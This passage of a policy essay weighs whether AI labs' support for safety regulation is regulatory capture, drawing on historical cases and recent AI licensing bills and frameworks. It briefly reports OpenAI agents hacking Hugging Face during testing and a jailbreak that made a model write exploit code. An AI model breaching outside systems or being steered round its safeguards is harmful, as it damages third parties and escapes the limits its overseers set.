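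The main reply to the cartel charge is that coordination can also reduce a risk that everyone shares. A railway that broke a cartel agreement by cutting its fares helped its passengers, but a lab that cuts its safety testing to release a model first may harm people who never bought anything from it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. An agreement to take more care before running such tests would restrict the labs, and might well save them money, but it would also protect companies like Hugging Face. In the game studied by Laufer and colleagues, a binding standard can benefit the companies and improve their product, although those companies are partners rather than competitors.

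Antitrust law is also a real obstacle to some of this cooperation. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, says that labs could save effort by sharing safety research, but that sharing it directly might expose them to antitrust investigations. He suggests using a government or private intermediary, and says that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry organisation, already acts as one. An intermediary could warn every lab about a dangerous fault in one lab's model without bringing rival executives together to discuss release dates. If this worked well, the labs would need a much smaller antitrust waiver than if they had to talk directly.

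The American Conservative accepts that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, but shows that the incumbents might benefit financially. It doesn't try to estimate how much safer a slower pace would make everyone else.

### Research on capture in AI

Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) is one of the few academic papers devoted to this worry. He supports caution because he thinks AI safety offers enormous potential for powerful organisations to enrich themselves unjustly through regulation. According to Dickinson, Metcalf's reasons are that the technology changes quickly, that companies know much more about it than regulators do, and that a few companies hold most of the resources. Metcalf also reviews proposals for preventing capture and, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the paper, finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. These are reasons to expect capture,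 but they don't show that it has happened.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out what people close to AI policy had seen. They spoke with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, with a few in Britain or the EU. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. They did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked the experts what AI regulation should achieve and what these companies wanted from it, then showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

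| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions lawmakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, including private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or giving them access to computing |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps the company |
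| Status | 7 | Benefiting from lawmakers' respect for executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage |

Wei and colleagues give Anthropic's voluntary safety policy as an example of agenda-setting, although they add that agenda-setting isn't always harmful. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured at the time, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had.

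The numbers are counts of opinions, and showing people a list probably encouraged them to mention what was on it. Still, they suggest that public records will miss a lot. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to see whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The researchers concluded that there was little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture. That is reassuring about comments, but a study of comments can't detect influence through private contact, such as a dinner with a senator.

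### When capture means weaker rules

Stigler's followers expect large companies to ask for too much regulation. Ball says this poorly describes the technology industry, which has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". He thinks large technology companies have more often exploited existing laws, and cites Lina Khan's account of how Amazon planned its growth around antitrust law. He worries more about other industries, where doctors, lawyers and teachers might lobby a central AI regulator to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review its work. Stigler's theory would then apply to the professions, with the AI companies as the newcomers.

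Ball offers little evidence for his claim about moats beyond the Amazon example. The claim also describes an industry that rarely asked for new regulators, whereas Anthropic has since asked for the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. The claim is still a useful warning against assuming that every technology company wants strict rules.

The interviews support Ball on this point. Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none, and only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors. One of them said that building moats wasn't yet a goal because AI developers had not managed to commercialise their products. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer holds for companies that earn tens of billions of dollars a year.

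The experts had seen companies in Europe try to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its compute thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. They also described efforts to move duties from the companies that develop models to the companies that use them. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that causes a bad outcome for the public, so this lobbying would count as capture if it succeeded and harmed the public. Their definition covers rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too lenient.

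Talk of safety can also help a company get lenient rules. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge (2025) show that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. For instance, a company might say it has developed a reliable test for dangerous abilities, and persuade lawmakers to accept a promise to run the test instead of passing an enforceable law. This is almost the opposite of what Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing, although both accusations involve a company that talks a lot about danger.

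Companies that want no regulation can likewise complain of regulatory capture to defeat rules they dislike, a tactic that a LessWrong post calls *reverse regulatory capture*. Wei and colleagues also doubt that some complaints of capture are sincere, and their examples include statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

A single rule can be too weak for the company that backs it and still too expensive for its rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, so that they can avoid spending more on compliance while their competitors have to catch up. Suppose a lab already spends $20 million a year on safety audits, and it persuades a legislature to require those audits instead of the $200 million a year of testing in a proposed bill. The lab's costs stay the same instead of rising by $180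 million a year, while a startup that has never paid for an audit has to find $20 million.

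## Incumbents that backed regulation of their own industries

Established companies have asked for regulation of their own industries since at least the 1880s, and researchers have compared what some of them wanted with what they got. The well-known cases probably make such support look more self-serving than it usually is, because historians and economists tend to write about it when they suspect a company's motives. Carmakers and tobacco companies, which fought safety rules and lost, provide a partial check on this bias.

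### The Chicago meatpackers

In the 1880s, refrigerated railway cars let a few large companies slaughter cattle in Chicago and sell the beef across the country more cheaply than local butchers could. Meanwhile, several European governments banned American pork, saying it carried a parasitic worm. In 1891 Congress introduced taxpayer-funded federal inspection of meat sold abroad or across state lines, and Germany and other countries soon lifted their bans.

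Historians disagree about who wanted the 1891 inspection law. Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, a libertarian history, says the big packers launched the campaign for inspection. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces the law to local slaughterhouses that were losing business to Chicago beef and to farmers who feared the power of the few large packers buying their cattle. He links the same worries to the antitrust law passed at about the same time. Mises Wiki's *Meat packing* also quotes him as finding no evidence of a major health problem from beef. If Libecap is right, small businesses were using a safety law against large ones, the reverse of what critics accuse big AI labs of doing.

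The 1906 law is a better example of incumbents supporting regulation. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of the Chicago plants, and within months Congress required new labels and inspection before slaughter and again after processing, as The New Atlantis recounts. Kolko, in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), argued that the largest packers welcomed inspection because it reassured foreign buyers and forced smaller competitors to meet the same standards. They objected mainly to paying for it, and when an early version of the bill charged them a fee for each animal, they persuaded Congress to spend $3 million a year of public money instead.

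Newman, a libertarian economist, thinks the big packers were mostly defending themselves against rivals who wanted even harsher rules. He argues, against Kolko, that the Chicago packers were one interest group among many, including rival packers, cattlemen, railways and local butchers (Legal History Blog, 2018). He still concludes that the big packers gained. Larger companies received more of the inspection subsidy, and the cost of complying with the 1906 law drove some smaller competitors out of business. The advantage lasted until the depression of 1920. Reliable statistics on food poisoning didn't exist in 1906, so nobody can say how much illness the inspectors prevented.

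### The airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

American airlines backed a law that kept out newcomers much more directly. In the 1930s they were losing money and undercutting each other, and their trade association asked Congress to regulate them. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 set up the system that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) later ran. An airline needed a certificate to fly a route between states, and the board controlled fares. People thought a young industry needed protection and subsidy to develop at all (FindLaw, 1998).

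The CAB never admitted a new trunk carrier, a large airline flying the main scheduled routes, as critics often point out. There were 16 trunk airlines in 1938, and they all kept their routes. Over the following decades the board turned down nearly a hundred petitions from companies that wanted to offer new service. After the Second World War it did admit small airlines to serve minor towns and allowed charter companies to operate, but an entrepreneur still could not start an airline that competed with United on its best routes.

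Passengers paid higher fares because of this. The board had no power over airlines that flew within a single state, and in the early 1970s those in California and Texas charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines did for trips of similar length. The regulated airlines replied that California had good weather and unusually busy routes. That objection is fair, but it probably doesn't explain such a large gap. In 1975 the board loosened its rules, allowing charter airlines to compete with regulated carriers and American Airlines to discount its fares by up to 45% (Library of Congress, 2022). Congress removed most of the controls in 1978.

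The airlines didn't get rich from their protection. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed by flying more often and serving better meals. Many planes flew half empty, so much of what passengers overpaid was wasted. Most of the large airlines still opposed deregulation, though United supported it.

Deregulation did not guarantee that newcomers would survive. People Express entered the market with low fares after 1978, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences* says that competitive pressure from the big carriers had put it out of business by 1986. A separate agency continued to regulate safety after 1978, and flying kept getting safer. The limits on entry could therefore be removed without removing the safety rules. The case is otherwise a poor guide to rules on dangerous products, because the CAB's main purpose was economic.

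### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's support for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the case in which a company's self-interest did the most good. CFCs were used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and DuPont made nearly a quarter of the world's supply. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont advertised that it would stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but *Du Pont*, a campaigners' case study, reports that its chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale" that same summer.

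Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, reconstructed DuPont's strategy with help from company officials. DuPont fought restrictions on CFCs in spray cans during the 1970s and lost. European governments rejected the American approach, so their producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market and were left with too many factories. The inflation-adjusted price of CFCs didn't rise for more than a decade.

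British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The following year, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. Strict American regulation also looked likely by then. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, a campaigner's account, describes a lawsuit that required the government to decide about domestic production. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for an international limit on CFCs.

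DuPont could expect to make money from regulation of CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. The substitutes were harder to make and required hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so few companies would be able to compete. But nobody would buy them while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Customers put up little resistance because coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If a $600 refrigerator contains $5 of coolant and the price of coolant rises tenfold, the refrigerator costs $645.

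DuPont's patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s, according to *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998), so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that the company changed sides because the patents were about to expire.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to halving CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while American regulators wanted ten. In March 1988 a scientific panel found that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within a week that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had already moved decidedly towards substitutes in 1986.

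The large chemical companies gained from the treaty, while small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they couldn't make the substitutes. But Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs in 1990 and limited some of the substitutes DuPont had hoped to sell, because they also damaged ozone. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or not to clean them at all, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

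The treaty greatly benefited the public. Countries have since phased out almost all production of the chemicals it covers, and a scientific assessment for the United Nations in 2022 expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance behind the treaty a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and think governments should look for more such coalitions. But the companies in them don't always want the most environmentally friendly product. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours, a company DuPont had spun off, met the head of the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017 to seek help promoting its newest coolants and holding off greener ones.

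### Philip Morris and the Tobacco Control Act

The internal papers of Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company in the United States, show unusually directly why a company asked for regulation. In the 1990s the company sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled in the industry's favour. Philip Morris then campaigned for Congress to give the FDA authority over tobacco.

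McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched papers that Philip Morris had to release under a legal settlement with 46 states, and found about 3,000 relevant documents among the more than 18,000 they retrieved. The company supported regulation partly because it wanted people to see it as a normal business. In a poll it commissioned in 2001, 50% of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but only 35% did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. The company also thought regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of the time than from a later Democratic one.

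Philip Morris ran 12 focus groups to find out which reasons for its support for regulation people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, so the company's public message was about stability and predictability. Trusting a company more because it admits to a commercial motive is therefore risky, since market research may have prompted the admission.

The documents show that Philip Morris wanted "reasonable" regulation to bar the FDA from eliminating nicotine or making cigarettes taste unappealing. The company wanted warnings to contain only text and cover 25% of the pack. It also wanted federal law to continue to override state warning rules and block certain lawsuits against the industry. When a senator's staff drafted a bill that would have removed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would do everything in its power to kill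 the bill. Philip Morris tried to hide its support for two bills from the public so that it would not seem to be dictating terms to Congress.

Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) lists its main provisions, and Philip Morris lost on several of them.

| Issue | What the act did |
|---|---|
| Nicotine | The FDA may order a reduction, but not to zero |
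| Flavours | Bans many of them, but exempts menthol |
| Warnings | Requires large pictures on the front and back of packs |
| State law | Lets states restrict marketing and sales, but not set their own product standards |
| New products | Need approval before sale, unless they were on the market by 15 February 2007 |
| Cost of regulation | Tobacco companies pay fees |

The fees depend largely on how much each company sells, so Philip Morris paid the most. The 1906 meatpackers had fared much better on costs. But Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, the market leader, because regulation tends to preserve existing market shares. Advertising limits make it hard for a new brand to become known, and most smokers have already heard of Marlboro. Barker's *Thank You for Regulating* (2009) quotes a tobacco researcher who proposed renaming an earlier version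 of the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act".

Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes in 2009 and still did a decade later. Meanwhile, the share of adults who smoked fell from about 21% to less than 12% by 2022, but taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes all contributed, so it is hard to say how much the act did. The picture warnings, one of the act's most valuable provisions, had little effect for years because cigarette companies challenged them in court. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* recounts that an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012 and that litigation delayed the next. Philip Morris did not join the first lawsuit, which its competitors brought.

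Few people anticipated how the approval rule would affect e-cigarettes. They barely existed in the United States in February 2007, so when the FDA extended the act to them in 2016, almost all of them needed approval, while the leading cigarettes did not. By the end of 2024, large tobacco companies owned every e-cigarette brand the FDA had authorised, including one that Philip Morris's parent company had bought. Millions of Americans were still buying unauthorised devices because the FDA was slow to enforce the rule. The law therefore put its heaviest burden on small companies that tried to obey it.

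Glantz and colleagues also worried that regulation would make cigarettes look respectable, and Philip Morris's own research suggested that this worry was justified. According to UCSF (2005), the company found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

### Mattel and the testing of toys

Mattel recalled millions of Chinese-made toys in 2007 because of lead paint and loose magnets. That September, the American toy industry's trade association, to which Mattel belonged, asked the federal government to make safety testing mandatory. In 2008, Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and required companies to have children's products tested by an approved laboratory before selling them.

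Manufacturers pay for these tests, and the cost depends more on the number of designs than on the number of toys sold. If testing a design costs $1,000, a company that makes 100,000 copies pays one cent per toy, while someone who carves 100 wooden trains pays $10 per train. Small toymakers formed an alliance to protest the law, which they said would put them out of business over a problem large importers had caused.

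The law also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the government's product-safety commission found that the laboratory was protected from the company's undue influence. Mattel, whose recalls had helped to cause the law, applied, and in 2009 the commission approved several of its laboratories. This spared Mattel much of the expense and inconvenience of outside testing. Any manufacturer could apply, but a small toymaker could hardly afford to build a laboratory.

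The exception can reasonably be defended because Mattel tested far more toys than most companies, its staff knew the products well, and the commission could withdraw its approval. But customers had wanted testing by someone with no stake in the result, and an employee who fails a popular toy in November has to deal with colleagues who want to sell it for Christmas.

Toy recalls fell by more than half in the three years after the law passed. That drop may exaggerate the law's effect, because 2007 and 2008 were unusually bad years and companies had their own reasons to check suppliers more carefully. Small toymakers complained about the testing burden almost immediately, but Congress took three years, until 2011, to let very small manufacturers avoid some of the outside tests.

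### Facebook and European data protection

In March 2019 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called in the Washington Post for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union had begun to enforce in May 2018. A year before the article, the public had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook had also given $200,000 to a campaign against a proposed California privacy law, but withdrew its support after the scandal.

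In 2021 Zuckerberg became more specific, telling Congress that platforms should keep their legal protection from lawsuits over users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful content. He suggested that the standard could depend on a platform's size. Facebook already had thousands of moderators, so the rule would probably have required little new from it. Congress didn't pass the proposal, and Facebook's support for regulation faded as the political pressure on it eased. In January 2025 Zuckerberg criticised Europe's growing number of internet laws and said he would work with President Trump to resist foreign governments' demands for censorship.

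The American law Zuckerberg wanted never passed, but the GDPR gives some idea of what a law of that kind would do. It limits how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of global revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on vendors, the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018 while appearing to be a user in France, and used software to record which vendors' servers each site contacted.

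Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with a standard index that adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Here a vendor's share s is the number of websites using it, as a percentage of all links between websites and vendors. Suppose three vendors have 50, 30 and 20 links. The index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. If a privacy law leaves them with 48, 24 and 12 links, their shares become about 57%, 29% and 14%, and the index rises to about 4,290. Every vendor has lost customers, but the largest now has a bigger share of the remaining links.

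Something similar happened when enforcement of the GDPR began.

| | Use of vendors after one week | Concentration after one week | Use of vendors at end of 2018 | Concentration at end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | −15% | +17% | Back to earlier level | Back to earlier level |
| Advertising vendors | −24% | +25.3% | −6% | +6.3% |

Three-quarters of the overall drop in vendor use happened within two days of the GDPR deadline, so other causes are unlikely. Google's and Facebook's services drove the increase in concentration. Concentration rose whether or not a site asked for consent, so the increase does not seem to depend on users being more willing to give large companies consent. Websites seem to have preferred the biggest vendors, perhaps because those vendors' services were better or looked legally safer.

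The longer-term figures are less reliable. The use of vendors had been growing for years, and the GDPR affected so many websites that Johnson and colleagues lacked a clean comparison group. The recovery is also weak evidence of how a strictly enforced law would work, because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until December 2020. The researchers had data on market shares but not prices, so they couldn't tell whether websites paid more.

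The effect on mobile apps looks larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the disappearance of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and reports that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that vanished had few users, but developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also mean fewer popular apps later. Using a model of how apps enter the market and how people choose between them, the paper estimates that the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

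That estimate depends on the model and doesn't count the value of better privacy. The figures for entry and exit compare the periods before and after the law, and Google was also removing poor apps from its store for its own reasons in those years. Still, the fall in new apps is too large to ignore. The two studies show that Facebook could have gained an advantage from a law that restricted its own use of data, but not that it supported privacy law for that reason.

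### Why support tends to come late

Most of these companies supported regulation only after it had become likely. DuPont and Philip Morris both fought it at first, and the toymakers asked for testing after a summer of recalls. Barker, drawing on another book by Kolko, says American railways did the same in the 1880s, resisting federal regulation until they realised it was inevitable and then working to shape a law that helped them. The airlines were an exception, because they wanted protection from each other and from newcomers more than they feared a harsher law.

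A company that expects regulation will compare a proposed rule with the rule it might get otherwise. Suppose a strict law would cost it $1 billion and has a 60% chance of passing if the company does nothing, for an expected cost of $600 million. Even a company that cares only about profit would then gain by supporting a milder law that costs it $300 million and keeps the strict one from passing. Its support shows only that it prefers the milder law to the risk of the strict one.

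Legislators may still be right to accept the milder law. Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol within three years, after new evidence showed worse damage to the ozone layer, and DuPont's original preferences soon mattered little. The Tobacco Control Act is harder to strengthen because Congress wrote into the act that the FDA can't ban cigarettes or require the removal of all their nicotine, whatever the agency learns about them. An incumbent's help in passing a law is less dangerous if regulators can tighten the law later without the incumbent's agreement.

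### Industries that fought and lost

For most of the 1970s, American carmakers opposed rules requiring airbags or other automatic protection. The Supreme Court later wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Congress required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, almost 30 years after the government first proposed such a rule. The government's road-safety agency estimates that front airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017. Early versions also killed nearly 300 people, many of them children, so the carmakers' warnings about the technology had some basis.

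Safety rules did not protect the American carmakers from competition. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler lost customers throughout those decades to Japanese companies such as Toyota and Honda, which had to meet the same standards and could easily afford to. This suggests that a costly safety rule protects incumbents less when their main rivals are also large.

The carmakers' resistance delayed the rule for a generation, which is the best argument for accepting an incumbent's self-interested help. DuPont changed its position only a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. If the American chemical industry had fought as long as the carmakers did, the damage to the ozone layer would have been much worse.

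The history of tobacco regulation is a reason to be more patient. Glantz and colleagues call smoke-free flights the one unequivocal public health victory over the tobacco industry in Congress, which passed the laws despite the industry's vehement opposition. The first law covered flights of up to two hours in 1988, and by 2000 smoking was illegal on all flights to and from the United States.

Earlier compromises with the tobacco industry worked out badly. A 1965 law put health warnings on cigarette packs, but it also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising, and the warnings gave the companies a defence in court. In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies worked together to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. That meant broadcasters no longer had to run free anti-smoking messages in reply, which had affected viewers more than the advertisements had. Johnson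 and colleagues also cite several studies which found that advertising restrictions made the cigarette market more concentrated.

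## Licensing and the power to block a model

A company can usually sell a product unless a law forbids it. Under licensing, a lab needs an agency's approval first, so a slow or hostile agency can keep the product off the market. Licensing may therefore be the most binding rule a lab can ask for, and also the one that could most easily keep newcomers out.

### From application to revocation

Licensing laws usually cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 would send models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy for testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). In a full licensing regime, a lab with such a model would apply to an agency and submit evidence such as test results for dangerous abilities, details of its security, and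 its plans for monitoring how people use the model. Officials would compare this evidence with a standard, then approve the model, approve it with conditions, or reject it.

The law also needs a deadline, and a rule for what happens when officials miss it. An agency with too few engineers will let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counts as approval, and hold up safe ones if it counts as refusal. A lab that was refused a licence could fix the fault and reapply, or challenge the decision in court. A licensed lab would still have to report accidents, and the agency could revoke its licence if the model proved more dangerous than the tests had suggested.

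A government can require permission before a company trains a model or before it releases one, or it can require neither and keep only the power to halt models already in use. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, combines all three powers. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a process for reviewing models. Labs would then need authorisation to develop advanced models and separate approval to deploy them, and the department could order a company to disable a dangerous system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary would decide which models count as advanced.

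The argument for requiring permission to train a model is that the model can do harm before release, for instance if a thief copies it or the lab loses control of it. But the model wouldn't exist yet, so officials would mostly be judging the applicant's security and its record with earlier models, which a newcomer doesn't have. Requiring permission before release gives officials a finished model to test. It matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies after release.

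A power to halt models already in use doesn't delay their release, but it can leave many models and incidents uncovered. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. It probably doesn't cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because the breach began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which could exclude a model that has just gone on sale.

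### Licensing proposals since 2023

Altman put licensing on the American political agenda on 16 May 2023, when he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits, and said new rules shouldn't hold back small companies or open-source developers. Not all big companies wanted licences; IBM's representative at the same hearing preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

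Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who chaired that hearing, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. Under it, an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep their licences, developers would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report incidents. The senators were already worried about regulatory capture and wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

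Markus Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest academic case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They concluded that governments need safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they knew how labs train models but also had a stake in the rules.

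Altman later changed his mind, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Amodei had supported only transparency laws in 2025, but in June 2026 he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software vulnerabilities, had shown that the risks were real. He compared frontier models with aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and argued that a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should ensure that models are tested and have unsafe releases "blocked or reversed".

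The FAA takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while labs replace their best models within months, so AI regulators could copy the principle but not the timetable. In the same essay, Amodei complains that new drugs spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline and wants faster approvals. He says that for the products AI helps to create, he worries more about regulation slowing progress than about it missing important risks, but for AI itself he worries more about missed risks.

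### The options in Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework with the essay, and it is milder than the aviation comparison suggests. An airliner can't enter service until the FAA has approved it, but Anthropic (2026) does not propose that every model wait for approval. The largest developers would test their models, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

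- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in place.

The catastrophe would have to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of an AI system, or automated research that makes those dangers worse. The agency could seek fines, or stop the developer from releasing more models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use.

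Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent overreach. Legislators could require the agency to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, but let it get a temporary order when a catastrophe was imminent. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike and let developers ask for fast review by a judge. They could also allow it to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Legislators could combine these options, or start with a lighter version and strengthen it later.

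Letting the agency act only on the listed violations would leave a serious gap. If a qualified evaluator with plenty of access agreed with a lab that its model was safe, and the agency's own engineers then discovered that the model could help design a virus, the agency would have no violation to act on. Anthropic partly answers this by suggesting that a government agency could eventually do the evaluator's job itself.

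Others in Washington have taken up the idea of a blocking power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combines this power with a duty of care for AI companies and preemption of state AI laws. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) notes that under Anthropic's own later draft, only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

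### The case against licensing

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded to the first licensing proposals. They argued that governments can't restrict models of a given ability to a few licensed developers for long, because training them keeps getting cheaper. If the cost halves every eight months, a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $125 million in two years. A regulator would have to license more and more developers, and foreign developers could ignore it.

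Supporters of licensing can reply that two years is worth having, because software companies could use the time to find and fix the flaws that the model exposes before criminals can train one like it. But the argument still counts against a fixed compute threshold, and Anthropic concedes in its framework that regulators may need to switch to a threshold based on what models can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought licensing could make AI less safe. If a few licensed models run most of the world's software, a single flaw affects everyone who uses them. They would rather protect the targets of an attack, for example by fixing vulnerable software. That works better for computers than for people, since a software patch can't protect anyone from a new virus. Licensing can also be combined with protecting targets, and half of Anthropic's framework concerns preparing society for biological and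 cyber attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about concentration is harder to answer, because even a good licensing law would probably leave fewer models to choose from.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere raised the more basic question of whether an agency could tell which AI models were safe enough to license. An agency can license doctors because the profession broadly agrees on what a doctor should know. Nobody had a comparable standard for a safe AI model, and the government had few people who could write or apply one. Such an agency might approve everything, refuse arbitrarily, or adopt whatever the leading companies recommended. They also warned that a licence may not match the harm it is meant to prevent. Licensing a model's developer, for example, does little to stop an employer from using AI to discriminate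 against job applicants.

Amodei answers that the risks are clearer now than in 2023 and 2024, and his proposals cover only four of them. That narrows the mismatch problem, but the events of June 2026 suggest that the lack of a standard was still a problem.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the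 government's concern.

Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and in one case write code to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same code. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak could help make a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the facts were still unclear.

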